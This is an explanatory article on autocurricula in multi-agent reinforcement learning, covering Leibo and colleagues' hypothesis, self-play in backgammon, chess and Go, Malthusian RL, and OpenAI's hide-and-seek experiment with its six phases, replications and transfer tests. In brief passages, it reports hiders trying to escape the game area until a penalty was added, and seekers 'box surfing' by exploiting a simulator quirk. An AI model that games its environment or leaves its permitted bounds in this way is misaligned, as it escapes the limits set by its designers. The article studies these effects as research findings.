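# Emergent autocurricula and tool use from multi-agent competition

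## What is an autocurriculum?

An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that learning agents create for one another as they adapt to each other. Suppose two programs learn a game by trial and error, each with the other as its opponent. When one finds a way to win, the other faces a new problem, and its solution becomes a new problem for the first. Nobody designs these problems. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind named the process in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), and proposed that such sequences help explain where new behaviour comes from in both machines and living things. The best-known experiment is a simulated game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI published the same year, in which the agents learned to use boxes and ramps against each other. It is still an open question whether the process would keep producing new behaviour, cycle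 through old behaviour, or stop at a limit set by the environment.

### The basic terms

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns its observations into actions. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well things went, and shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. An episode is one complete play. Rewards often arrive late. A backgammon program, for example, may be rewarded only at the end of a game, when it has won or lost, and the learning method then has to divide the credit or blame among all the earlier moves.

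An agent that learns by small improvements can get stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a very different policy would earn far more reward. One remedy is a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that a researcher arranges so that easier tasks prepare the agent for harder ones.

When several agents learn in the same environment, each one's reward depends on what the others do. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. A best response is a strategy that earns the most reward against a given opponent. If a goalkeeper always dives left, the best response is to shoot right. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so nobody gains by changing alone. Penalty takers and goalkeepers reach one when both choose their sides at random in the right proportions. Self-play means training an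 agent against current or past copies of itself, though *A Survey on Self-Play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses the term for play against other evolving agents.

### The problem problem

Leibo and colleagues begin with a version of Go that has only one player, who tries to surround as much territory as possible with black stones on a 19 by 19 grid. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and a learner who has found it has nothing left to learn. When a second player answers each black stone with a white one, the white stones become barriers to black's expansion, and the simple puzzle becomes the game that people have played for millennia.

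Much AI research studies a single agent learning alone. If intelligence is the ability to adapt to many different and complex environments, a definition taken from earlier work, such an agent can become no more intelligent than its environments require. Going further requires people to build more environments, which is slow work, much like designing video games. "Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction" calls this bottleneck the "problem problem" and suggests that in nature, species set tasks for one another. For example, early photosynthesising organisms were the main source of oxygen in the atmosphere, and so created the conditions for all the later organisms that depend on it.

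### How one player's change becomes the other's task

Suppose a game has two players. The first can attack or stay at home, and the second can guard its store or wander off. While the first stays at home, the second gets the same reward for guarding as for wandering, so its rewards don't push it towards either. Once the first player learns to attack, guarding brings more reward than wandering, and a second player that follows its rewards will learn to guard. When it guards well, attacking is no longer worthwhile, and the first player has something new to learn. Leibo and colleagues call this kind of change in the value of one policy relative to others a challenge. A curriculum is a sequence of challenges, and an autocurriculum is a sequence that the interacting learners produce themselves.

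In reinforcement learning, an agent usually has to give up the action that looks best now and then to learn about the others. Neither player in the example has to do this. Each can always take the action that currently looks best and will still end up in unfamiliar situations, because the opponent keeps changing which action that is. This has been called "exploration by exploitation". It also gives learners a way out of local optima, since a policy that was good enough against an earlier opponent may lose to the current one, and the learner is then trained away from it by the drop in reward.

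If agents only had to choose a strategy, the sequence would be short, because attack or stay and guard or wander give only four combinations, which the players would soon try. The hypothesis therefore also depends on the difference between choosing a strategy and learning to carry it out. In the payoff tables of game theory, "guard" is a single move. In a simulated world with bodies and walls, it is a long string of turning, walking, pushing and waiting, and an agent that would profit from guarding may have no policy that does it. A policy that produces such a string is called an implementation policy. Every time a rival changes strategy, the learner may have to work out a new implementation, and under the hypothesis this is where innovations should arise, meaning new, robust and repeatable abilities to solve problems. The distinction also matters for interpreting experiments, since two agents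 can repeat the same strategic exchange many times while the details of their play differ each time.

### Rivals outside, conflict inside

In this vocabulary, a challenge that comes from a rival is exogenous, and one that comes from competition or failed coordination among a group's own members is endogenous. The classification depends on the level of analysis, because most "adaptive units" (anything that evolves or learns, such as a species, a learning program or a society) consist of smaller ones. A village, for example, faces exogenous challenges from other villages and endogenous ones from conflicts among its members. An indivisible agent can face only exogenous challenges.

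The main example of the endogenous kind is a commons, such as a fishery. Each boat that takes more fish keeps the whole extra catch and bears only a share of the depletion, so everyone takes more until the stock collapses. One fisher cannot prevent this by fishing less, because a single boat makes too little difference. Institutions, which are systems of rules, norms or beliefs, can help by changing what people gain or lose from their actions, for example by punishing those who overfish. But punishing others takes effort, and each member would prefer to leave it to the rest. Enforcement is therefore a second social dilemma, and an institution to make members enforce the rules creates a third. Leibo and colleagues call this the "no-free-lunch" property of social dilemmas and think it can generate challenges of steadily growing scope. Their evidence from machine learning is limited to what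 they call hints, chiefly a simulation in which some agents learned to punish those who over-exploited a common resource.

The regress stops in some models. Punishing may reduce a member's payoff much less than cooperating does, many members may coordinate to share the burden, or a cheat's bad reputation in one activity may carry over to the next. The paper argues that monitoring often takes substantial resources, that coordination needs demanding arrangements of its own, and that a reputation system creates new information for cheats to falsify. These are fair points about real fisheries and irrigation schemes, but they do not prove that every solution must create another dilemma, and the paper lists formalising this property among its open questions.

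### Early support: backgammon, chess and Go

The 2019 paper makes an argument without running its own experiment, and it relies on earlier results in self-play. The oldest is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from IBM. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that chose the moves for both sides. After every move, the training method adjusted the network's estimate of the outcome towards the estimate it gave one move later, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. The network began with random weights, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. It learned elementary tactics, such as hitting exposed pieces, within a few thousand games, and subtler concepts after several tens of thousands. With only the raw board as input, it reached a strong intermediate level in 200,000 games. Later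 versions were stronger, and one lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. These versions also received input features that Tesauro had designed by hand, so their strength did not come from self-play alone.

Researchers disagreed about how much self-play contributed to the success of Tesauro's backgammon program. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, dropped Tesauro's learning method but kept the self-play. They started with a network whose weights were all zero. In each generation, they made a slightly mutated copy, had the two play a few games and, if the copy won enough of them, moved the original's weights 5 per cent of the way towards the copy's. After 100,000 generations, the network won about 40 per cent of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained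 on the preferences of human experts.

They then ran the comparison most relevant to autocurricula, training the learner against one fixed opponent throughout. It learned fast against a weak opponent and then levelled off, but learned very slowly at first against a strong one because it hardly ever won. A matching version that played against itself did better than any of the fixed-opponent runs (each curve is an average of four). Pollack and Blair attribute this to self-play automatically supplying an opponent of the right strength, which keeps the chance of winning near one half.

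Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, replied that they had underrated the learning method. His own network of the same size from 1992 won nearly 56 per cent of its games against Pubeval. He estimated the gap at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale of human tournaments, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated their procedure, it stalled at 41 per cent. The two findings are compatible, because an opponent of matching strength provides better problems and the learning algorithm determines how much the learner learns from them.

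Backgammon may also be unusually well suited to self-play. The dice lead to positions that neither side would have chosen, and for most of the game both sides still have a real chance of winning. Tesauro had warned that in games without chance, a program might explore only a narrow set of positions and settle on a horrible strategy that holds up when the program plays itself. Pollack and Blair called such outcomes "mediocre stable states". The learner keeps the game within a narrow range where its copy never exposes the weakness, so it never has to correct it.

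Chess and Go have no dice, and there the strongest evidence came almost two decades later, from DeepMind's AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave the program the rules of each game and no other knowledge of it. A neural network takes a position and outputs move probabilities $p$ and an estimate $v$ of the final result. A search then simulates continuations from that position, with the network as its guide, and returns better move probabilities $\pi$, from which the program picks the moves for both sides. When the game ends with the result $z$ (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), training changes the network's weights $\theta$ so as to reduce

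$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term pulls the predicted result towards the real one, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the last keeps the weights small. The updated network plays the next games, so the opponent improves as fast as the learner. The designers added random noise to the network's move probabilities to make up for the lack of dice.

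AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training on more than 5,000 specialised processors, and the fully trained version lost none of 100 games against it. During training, it also discovered each of the twelve most popular human openings on its own. Leibo and colleagues point out that by the end it had stopped using some of the openings it favoured midway, presumably because it had found better ones. These results make it plausible that self-play in a rich enough game keeps producing new strategies for a long time. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because they don't separate the effect of the improving opponent from the effects of search and computing power.

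### Malthusian reinforcement learning

A larger DeepMind group, including three of the same people, ran a more direct test in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2018). They extended self-play beyond two players and let success change the size of the population, drawing on Thomas Malthus's argument that populations grow when incomes rise. Their agents belong to species, and all members of a species share one policy network. The agents live on islands, which are separate copies of the same environment. After each episode, the algorithm compares the average reward a species earned on each island and sends more of its members to the islands where it did well, while a correction term keeps a few on the poorer ones. The total across all islands stays at 960, so growth on one island means shrinkage elsewhere. A strategy that earns high rewards on an island therefore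 attracts more agents there, and the crowding may make it less rewarding.

The group tried this in a game called Clamity. Agents start as larvae in the middle of a map and can swim or settle at any time. Settling turns an agent into a clam, which can never move again but collects food until the episode ends at step 250. Richer patches of nutrients lie more than ten steps away, initially out of sight. Settling at step $t$ earns $250 - t$ times the feeding rate, so settling one step earlier always looks better to a lone agent. It therefore learns to settle on the first step and never reaches the richer patches. With many agents, settling immediately is less attractive because clams whose shells touch collect nothing. The agents spread out to avoid one another, and some reach the patches.

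The researchers scored each species on how well its members did when playing alone. Those from the Malthusian regime swam out to the patches. Agents trained alone by ordinary methods never reached them. With intrinsic motivation added, here a bonus for reaching states that the agent predicts badly, they found the patches only occasionally, by luck. However, agents from islands with a constant population of 32 also discovered the patches, though less consistently, and eventually went back to settling at once. Crowding therefore seems to explain most of the effect, while the changing population sizes make it steadier. The researchers had also designed Clamity so that competition pushes agents outward, towards the reward. In a world without this design, competition might just as well push agents towards nothing of value.

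A second game, Allelopathy, dealt with the division of labour. Agents eat two kinds of shrub and earn more the longer they stick to one kind. Each kind suppresses the growth of the other, so an agent that eats only one kind benefits from neighbours that eat only the other. Populations of four species earned more, in total and per agent, than populations of a single species. The single species had to fit both diets into one network, along with a way to decide which agent should follow which diet.

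### What can be tested

The general hypothesis is hard to refute as worded, because multi-agent systems need only "sometimes" produce autocurricula, and the challenges only "may" become more complex "under certain conditions". Researchers can test narrower claims within it by comparing agents that learned among rivals with agents that learned alone by the same algorithm, as in Clamity, or by replacing the adapting opponent with a fixed one, as Pollack and Blair did. They can also save copies of the agents at intervals and check whether late copies beat early ones, and whether they do better on some task outside the game. From the results of many such matches, they can work out which strategies beat which, and so distinguish a new challenge from the return of an old one. The claims about human evolution are much harder to test, since a training run can show that a mechanism works in a simulation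 but not that it played a part in our ancestors' evolution.

Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a supply of new challenges. In a game with few strategies, they expect the players to approach a Nash equilibrium, where neither has a reason to change strategy. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, the same challenges may recur forever. Their mechanism, including the theory that intelligence grew from the need to outwit one's companions, applies to other animals as much as to humans, yet only humans have kept accumulating innovations. They propose that the difference is our exceptionally long cultural memory. People copy what others have worked out, so the counter to an old trick is not forgotten and the trick does not become effective again. Most successful self-play algorithms do something similar on a smaller scale by training the learner against a large and varied set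 of its own past versions, although AlphaZero succeeded with only the latest one.

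## What did the hide-and-seek agents learn, and in what order?

Testing the hypothesis of Leibo and colleagues requires a world in which a strategy is easy to name but hard to carry out. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) built such a world around hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. Two teams of simulated agents, the hiders and the seekers, play in an arena with boxes, ramps and walls. Over several hundred million games, the teams went through six phases, each with a new dominant strategy or counter-strategy. In Synced's *Why Playing Hide-and-Seek Could Lead AI to Humanlike Intelligence* (2019), Baker says the group chose the game mostly for its simple rules. His co-author Yi Wu places the environment somewhere between the simple two-dimensional worlds that researchers often use and the video game StarCraft.

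### The rules

Each episode lasts 240 steps and has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes and two ramps. The simulator generates new walls and rooms for each episode and scatters the objects among them, so memorising a sequence of moves helps little. For the first 96 steps (40 per cent), the seekers cannot move and no agent receives any reward, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena.

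Scoring starts at step 97. At each step, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of the seekers' sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite, so the contest between the teams is zero-sum. An agent that goes too far outside the play area receives −10. According to Synced, the researchers introduced a penalty because some hiders had tried to escape from the game area.

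The agents are spheres that can move, turn, and grab or lock objects. An agent can grab only objects that are close by and in front of it, and it drags a box along while holding it. A locked object stays in place until a member of the team that locked it unlocks it. Both teams can lock objects, but the hiders get 96 steps to do so before the seekers can move.

The reward does not depend on whether agents touch objects. Moving a box helps a hider only if the box later blocks a seeker's view, so if the agents learn to use boxes and ramps, it must be because doing so helps them hide or seek.

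### How the training works

All the hiders and seekers share one policy network, which improves through self-play, so their opponents tend to be about the right strength, as in Pollack and Blair's backgammon experiments. Each agent still acts on its own observations and its own memory of the game so far. When Baker and colleagues gave every agent a separate network, all six phases still appeared, but the agents needed more episodes to reach them.

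The network receives a list of the objects and other agents, with numbers such as position and speed, rather than camera images. The list leaves out whatever is behind the agent or out of its line of sight, and its length changes from game to game. The network processes the list with attention, which language models use to relate the words of a text to one another and which here relates objects. It turns each entry into a vector (a row of numbers), compares the vectors with one another and updates each with information from the entries most relevant to it. The order of the entries makes no difference, so what an agent learns about one box carries over to the others. A network with fixed input slots would have to learn separately what to do about the same box in each slot.

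The learning algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method of reinforcement learning. The policy network gives a probability for each possible action, and the agent draws its action from these probabilities. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. After a batch of games, the algorithm compares what happened with what the critic predicted. If an action led to more reward than predicted, its advantage $A_t$ is positive and the algorithm makes the action more likely. If the advantage is negative, it makes the action less likely. In its standard form, PPO maximises the average of

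$$\min\bigl(r_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\bigr),$$

where $r_t$ is the new probability of the action divided by its old probability. The clip function holds this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, so the algorithm gains nothing by going further in one update. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a common setting, an action that succeeded and had a probability of 10 per cent is worth raising to 12 per cent but no higher before the agents collect new games. This restraint is useful when the opponents are changing too, since a large jump would rest on games against opponents who are already out of date.

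During training, the critic receives the complete state of the arena, including what walls and boxes hide from the agents. If a seeker is coming around a box toward a hider who can't see it, the critic lowers its prediction of the hider's future reward before the seeker arrives. This keeps the algorithm from penalizing whatever action the hider happened to take just before it was discovered. The critic doesn't choose actions, so the trained agents play without this extra information.

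Batch size, the amount of data used per update, also mattered a great deal. OpenAI reports that runs with the two smallest batch sizes it tried never reached the fourth phase within the episode limit.

### The six phases

The approximate episode counts below come from Baker and colleagues, except the last, which comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Phase | Team with the new strategy | Total episodes | Episodes since the previous phase |
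|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | both | from the start | – |
| Fort building | hiders | 25 million | 25 million |
| Ramp use | seekers | 100 million | 75 million |
| Ramp defence | hiders | 110 million | 10 million |
| Box surfing | seekers | 380 million | 270 million |
| Surf defence | hiders | 458 million | 78 million |

**Running and chasing.** At first the agents moved aimlessly. Seekers that happened to follow a hider kept it in view and earned more, and hiders that happened to slip behind a wall did better than those in the open, so both behaviours became more common. Once the seekers could chase well, running away was a weak defence, especially for a team of three, because the whole team loses its reward if any hider is visible. The hiders now needed a way to block the seekers' view for the rest of the game.

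The hiders learned to build forts around themselves during the preparation time by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them in place. In a simpler arena that already contained a room, they pushed boxes into the doorways. Without the locks, a seeker could drag a box aside and walk in.

A sealed fort is hard for seekers to learn to beat because a seeker outside it loses one point per step whether it circles the walls, pushes at them or stands still. The rewards don't favour any of these actions, and they won't favour using ramps until a ramp has got some seeker over a wall. The seekers presumably depended on lucky accidents, which randomness in their actions and in the layouts would occasionally have produced. This is a limit on "exploration by exploitation", since a rival's new strategy can make the old behaviour worthless without making a better one easier to find.

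**Ramp use.** The boxes are too high for an agent to climb unaided, so the seekers learned to push a ramp up against the fort, run up it and jump in. Sealing the fort was no longer enough to protect the hiders, who now also had to deal with the two ramps they had been able to ignore.

**Ramp defence.** The hiders began using part of the preparation time to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. In the simpler arena, they took the ramp into the room with them. The seekers could no longer bring a ramp to the fort, and the boxes were still too high to climb. However, agents could still run up a locked ramp.

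The seekers eventually learned box surfing. A seeker drags a box to one of the locked ramps, runs up the ramp onto the box and rides it across the arena to the fort, able to see over walls as it moves. This works because the simulator lets an agent push itself along even when it is standing on the box it is holding. Every unlocked box was now a danger to the hiders, including boxes far from the fort that they had no use for.

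In the **surf defence** stage, the hiders learned to lock all the boxes before they built their shelter. With the boxes and ramps locked, the seekers had nothing to ride. This took more preparation time, since the hiders had to visit every object in the arena and still build the shelter.

### The pace of change

In both exchanges over the fort, the seekers took much longer to find a way in than the hiders took to counter it. The seekers learned to use ramps after 75 million episodes, and the hiders countered this in 10 million. Box surfing took the seekers about 270 million episodes, and the hiders countered it in 78 million. The difference fits what each team had to learn. By the time ramps became a threat, the hiders could already move objects and lock them in place, so they only had to apply this to ramps. Box surfing requires a long chain of actions, including moving a box away from the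 hiders and towards a ramp at the edge of the arena, and a seeker gains nothing from completing only part of the chain.

The episode counts are approximate, so the order of the phases and the rough lengths of the intervals are more informative than the individual numbers. The intervals in Baker and colleagues' main account add up to about 110 million episodes before ramp defence. In their separate experiment on the effects of scale, agents trained with the standard settings took 132.3 million episodes to reach that phase, 20 per cent more. The difference could come from rounding, chance differences between training runs or different ways of deciding when a phase has begun. Quanta Magazine also puts the start of box surfing at almost 390 million games, slightly later than the paper does.

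Reaching surf defence took 458 million episodes of 240 steps each, or about 110 billion steps. Synced reports that training took three to four days on 16 GPUs and 4,000 CPUs. Baker, quoted in Benson's *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, says it took five days, with around 4,000 games running in parallel. The longer figure agrees better with the scaling experiment, which took 34 hours to reach ramp defence. At that speed, 458 million episodes would take just under five days.

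### The phase that looked like the last

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last phase. They had foreseen chasing and forts, and according to Quanta Magazine, none of the first four phases surprised them. Their expectation was reasonable because the seekers needed height to get into a fort, only the ramps provided it, and the hiders had locked the ramps far from where they hid. Baker told Benson that box surfing was probably what surprised the team most. OpenAI likewise describes some of the strategies as ones "we did not know our environment supported."

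If the researchers had stopped the run at 300 million episodes, before box surfing appeared, they would have reported only four phases. They would have seen nearly 200 million episodes without a new phase and could easily have concluded that no new strategies would emerge. A long period without a new phase is therefore weak evidence that no strategies remain to be learned, at least when the next one takes many steps and brings no reward until it is complete.

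### A late game, step by step

The following game is invented, but it follows the rules and the strategies the agents learned. It is set at around 400 million episodes, when the seekers can surf and the hiders have not yet learned to prevent it. The game has two hiders, two seekers, five boxes and two ramps.

During the first 96 steps, one hider drags the nearer ramp to the edge of the play area, locks it, and then does the same with the other ramp. Its teammate pulls three boxes into the gap between two walls and locks them. When the preparation time ends, both hiders are behind the boxes, two unlocked boxes remain outside, and everyone's score is still zero.

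At step 97 the seekers can move. They see nobody, so each hider starts to gain a point per step and each seeker starts to lose one. One seeker reaches the fort and tries to pull a box away, but the box is locked and only the hiders can unlock it. The other seeker drags a loose box to the edge of the arena, next to a locked ramp. It runs up the ramp, moves onto the box, grabs it and rides back towards the fort. At step 180 it looks over the wall and sees a hider. From then on each seeker gains a point per step and each hider loses one, and the seeker keeps the hiders in view until the game ends.

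The hiders were out of sight for 83 steps and in sight for 61, so each hider finishes with +22 and each seeker with −22, even though the seekers broke into the best fort the hiders could build. The seekers would have won if they had arrived by step 168. Seekers can therefore keep improving at surfing long after one first manages it, because each step a seeker saves on the way raises its score by two points, as it gains a point instead of losing one.

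If the hiders have learned surf defence, they also lock the two spare boxes, so the seekers have nothing to ride and each hider finishes with +144, the highest possible score. Two hiders with five boxes may have time to do this. A lone hider in an arena with nine boxes has to deal with eleven objects in 96 steps, which leaves fewer than nine steps for each, including walking and building. If it leaves one box unlocked, the seekers can ride it.

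### Why a new skill need not bring more reward

The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned to defend against surfing by locking every box. Baker and colleagues think this is probably because teams of one or two hiders often didn't have time to lock them all.

There is also a more general reason. In a contest between learners, the reward measures how a team does against its current opponent, and the opponent is improving too. Let $p$ be the share of the scored steps in which a seeker sees at least one hider. Leaving aside the penalty for going out of bounds, a hider's average reward per step is

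$$(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p.$$

Suppose that $p$ is 0.3 before the seekers learn to surf, which gives the hiders a reward of 0.4 per step. If the seekers surf skilfully and the hiders have no defence, $p$ rises to 0.5 and the hiders' reward drops to zero. A partial defence lowers $p$ to 0.4 and raises the reward to 0.2, so learning will reinforce it. But the reward is still below the original 0.4, so judged by reward alone, the hiders seem to have become worse at the game even though they have gained a skill.

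A team's reward can also rise without the team improving, if its opponents get worse. If both teams improve at the same rate, the reward stays level, just as it would if neither had learned anything. OpenAI makes the same point about its experiment and concludes that reward alone is not enough to measure progress when several agents learn together.

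## How well are the six phases established?

If reward cannot show when the agents learned something new, the evidence for the six phases has to come from other measurements. An obvious candidate is a rating such as Elo, which chess federations use. Researchers let saved copies of the agents play one another and give each a number. A copy whose rating is $d$ points above its opponent's should collect a share

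$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

of the points, so a lead of 200 means about 76 per cent. Ratings can reveal that later copies beat earlier ones even while the reward stays level. But as Baker and colleagues point out, a higher rating does not reveal whether a team found a new strategy or got better at an old one. Seekers that surf to the fort in 70 steps instead of 85 will win more games and gain points without changing their strategy. A new skill can also lower a rating. Hiders that lock every loose box waste preparation time if they are playing older seekers that cannot surf.

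### Counting boxes and ramps

The researchers therefore measured what the agents did with the objects. They recorded the largest distance that any box or ramp moved during the preparation time and the game. They also counted the locked boxes and ramps at the end of each period.

The changes in these numbers fit the phases. When the hiders learned to build forts, they moved and locked many more boxes during the preparation time. When the seekers learned to use ramps, the ramps moved more once the seekers were free. The hiders locked more boxes in advance once they learned surf defence. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. This supports the view that single hiders ran out of time.

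Box surfing had the smallest effect on the measurements, a slight increase in box movement after the preparation time. Seekers could produce the same increase by dragging loose boxes around aimlessly, because the measure records how far a box moved but not its direction or whether an agent was on top of it. Surfing certainly happened, since OpenAI published videos and step-by-step traces of games that contain it. The measurements are meant to show that a behaviour became common across many games, but they are only weak evidence that surfing did. They would also miss any new strategy that involved neither moving nor locking objects.

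The curves are averages over three independent training runs. Three runs are enough to make a fluke unlikely, but too few to estimate how often a run would stall or how much the timing varies. OpenAI's other experiments provide some further support. All six phases also appeared in the runs with separate networks and in some of the arenas with less randomness, though other arenas with less randomness produced as few as two.

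### What the agents needed to get that far

Baker and colleagues also varied the training set-up and timed how long the agents took to reach ramp defence. The standard version took 34 hours and 31.7 billion frames, with a network of 1.6 million parameters and a batch size of 64,000. The batch size counts chunks of ten consecutive steps, so each batch held 640,000 steps of play. Halving the batch size hardly changed the number of episodes needed, but training took longer because it required more updates. Batch sizes of 16,000 and 8,000 proved too small. A plausible reason is that successful uses of a ramp are rare at first, so a small batch may contain too few of them to outweigh chance differences between the other games.

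Progress through the phases also depended on giving the critic the full state of the arena. When the critic received only what the agents could observe, training with the same computing budget never got past ramp use. The full state probably helps with ramp defence because the hiders have to lock the ramps long before a seeker would have fetched one, and the critic's value estimate can immediately reflect that the ramps are out of reach.

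Smaller design changes could also drastically increase the amount of training needed, such as giving each agent its own lock instead of one shared with its team, or changing the minimum number of long boxes. Replacing the attention layer with a simpler one that pools the information about all the objects made the agents need more games but slightly less time, because each game took less computation.

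As in backgammon, a well-matched opponent is not enough without a learning algorithm that can use it. The tests stop at the fourth phase, so they don't show what the agents need for surfing.

### Attempts to repeat the experiment

*SRL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2023) came closest to repeating the original experiment. The team built a system for running reinforcement learning on large computer clusters and tested it on hide-and-seek with OpenAI's arena, network design and PPO settings. Their agents went through the first four phases in the same order and reached ramp defence up to five times faster than OpenAI reported. In an arena with twice the area, which OpenAI did not try, training took almost twice as long with the same computing power.

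This is good evidence that the first four phases do not depend on a quirk of OpenAI's training software, though it is not fully independent, because Yi Wu co-wrote both papers. Mei and colleagues describe only four phases and write as if the original had found only four, so their work neither confirms nor contradicts the last two.

*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) likewise reports four stages, in a small version with one room, two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. OpenAI's one-room version, where the hiders take the ramp inside, also stopped at four.

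Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) changed much more in *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*. Their agents fly, so they replaced the ramps with windows and doorways that the hiders can block. They report running and chasing and a form of fort building, and they count flying up through a window as "ramp use". They also report that their hiders learned to build shelters after 2.3 million steps with a batch size of 3,072, compared with 25 million steps and a batch size of 64,000 in the original.

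Both comparisons mix up units. OpenAI's 25 million are episodes of 240 steps each, or 6 billion steps, and its batches contained 640,000 steps. In matching units, the apparent speed-up grows from about 11-fold to about 2,600-fold. A gap this large suggests that the two groups of agents were solving different problems. Kamal and colleagues rewarded their hiders for closing a door or window and led them through four levels of increasing difficulty. Without the levels, the hiders learned only to run away in the 3.3 million steps of the comparison. The study is therefore a useful example of a human-designed curriculum, but it cannot confirm that competition produces fort building without one.

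Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, rebuilt the game for speed. Their engine, Madrona, runs about 32,000 copies of the arena at once on a single graphics card (an RTX 4090) and simulates 1.9 million environment steps per second. To work out how long it would need for OpenAI's 31.7 billion frames, one has to check that a frame and a step are the same thing. They are. OpenAI's 132.3 million episodes times 240 steps gives 31.7 billion, and Madrona's episodes also have 240 steps, in each of which all the agents act once. The simulation would take

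$$\frac{31.7 \times 10^{9}}{1.9 \times 10^{6}} \approx 16{,}700 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 4.6 hours. This leaves out the time for running and updating the networks. In preliminary training tests, the simulation took 54 per cent of the total, which would bring the time to ramp defence to about 8.6 hours on one card, compared with OpenAI's 34 hours on a cluster.

Shacklett and colleagues estimate that the whole sequence would take about a day and a half. They count seven phases rather than six and put the total at 115 billion steps. They also expect the first ramp use in under four hours, but that figure seems to cover only the simulation, since the 24 billion steps involved would take about six and a half hours with learning included. These are all projections, not results of a full training run.

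A full run on Madrona might not reproduce the last two phases anyway. OpenAI used the MuJoCo physics simulator, while Madrona has its own, simpler physics. The movement that makes surfing possible may not work there.

No published run outside OpenAI appears to have reached box surfing or surf defence. *AgentGarten* (2026), a rerun, uses pretrained models, so it does not test what agents learn from scratch. The first four phases are therefore well supported, while the evidence for the last two comes from OpenAI's own runs. OpenAI released the code for its environments, and Madrona is fast enough that the computation required is no longer much of an obstacle.

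### Does competition scale better than curiosity?

Baker and colleagues also claim that competition "may scale better with increasing environment complexity" than intrinsic motivation does. To test this, they put agents in the same kind of arena but replaced the hide-and-seek reward with a bonus for novelty. All the agents and objects started in one quarter of the arena, so that the agents would gain something by exploring the rest.

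They tried two kinds of exploration bonus. Count-based exploration gives a bonus of $0.1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has been in that state, so the bonus for the hundredth visit is a tenth as large as for the first. In random network distillation, one network with fixed random weights turns each state into a row of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that row. The bonus is the prediction error, which tends to be large in states unlike those the agent has already seen.

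The researchers tracked how far the agents and boxes moved in an episode as a rough measure of meaningful interaction, with three runs of each kind. The count-based agent moved around and pushed boxes most when the count covered only the boxes' positions on the floor. Box movement fell substantially when the researchers added rotation and speed to the count. It was also low when one to three agents received the bonus for the full set of observations, though random network distillation did slightly better than counting in that case.

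The number of possible combinations helps explain the fall. The method divides each number into 30 ranges, so the two coordinates of one box give 900 combinations. Adding one number for rotation and two for speed raises the total to more than 24 million. The method then compresses these, but the problem remains. Almost anything the agent does now leads to a new combination, so it can earn the bonus by nudging or spinning a box and has little reason to carry it across the arena. To get useful behaviour, somebody has to decide in advance that position is what matters, which wasn't necessary for the hide-and-seek agents.

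I take this as fair evidence against these two exploration methods, but as weak evidence about scaling.

The researchers changed both the state description used to calculate the bonus and the number of agents at the same time. A claim about scaling would require training competing agents in a series of increasingly complex worlds, which they did not do. Box movement is also a doubtful measure of skill, because an agent with a bonus for new box positions is rewarded directly for moving boxes, while hiders who have mastered surf defence lock them in place.

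Competition also depends on human choices. OpenAI's researchers had to devise a game with locks, ramps and a preparation time in which the interesting features of a state mattered, though they did not have to pick out those features.

### Five tests outside the game

Success at tasks other than hide-and-seek would be better evidence of general skill. Baker and colleagues devised five single-agent tests with the same kinds of objects and actions. They compared agents pretrained on hide-and-seek to agents pretrained with count-based exploration and to agents that started from random weights.

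In *object counting*, the agent cannot move. It watches six boxes slide left or right until they disappear behind walls, then has to report how many went each way. The researchers froze the network and trained only a small classifier on its memory, so the test measures what the memory already contains.

*Lock and return* takes place in six connected rooms. The agent must find a box, lock it and return to where it started. In *sequential lock*, four boxes lie in three rooms without doors, and the agent must lock them in an order it can discover only by trying. It must use ramps to move between rooms.

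The other two tests involve building. In *construction from blueprint*, the agent places boxes on one to four marked sites. In *shelter construction*, it has to surround a cylinder with boxes. The test checks 100 lines of sight from the outer walls, and the agent loses reward for each one that reaches the cylinder.

| Test | Result of hide-and-seek pretraining | Change over the six phases |
|---|---|---|
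| Object counting | slightly worse than count-based pretraining | by far the best in phase 1 |
| Lock and return | slightly better than both alternatives | better with each phase |
| Sequential lock | slightly better than both alternatives | better as training went on |
| Construction from blueprint | slightly better than both alternatives | no clear relation |
| Shelter construction | same final score as random weights, slightly slower | no clear relation |

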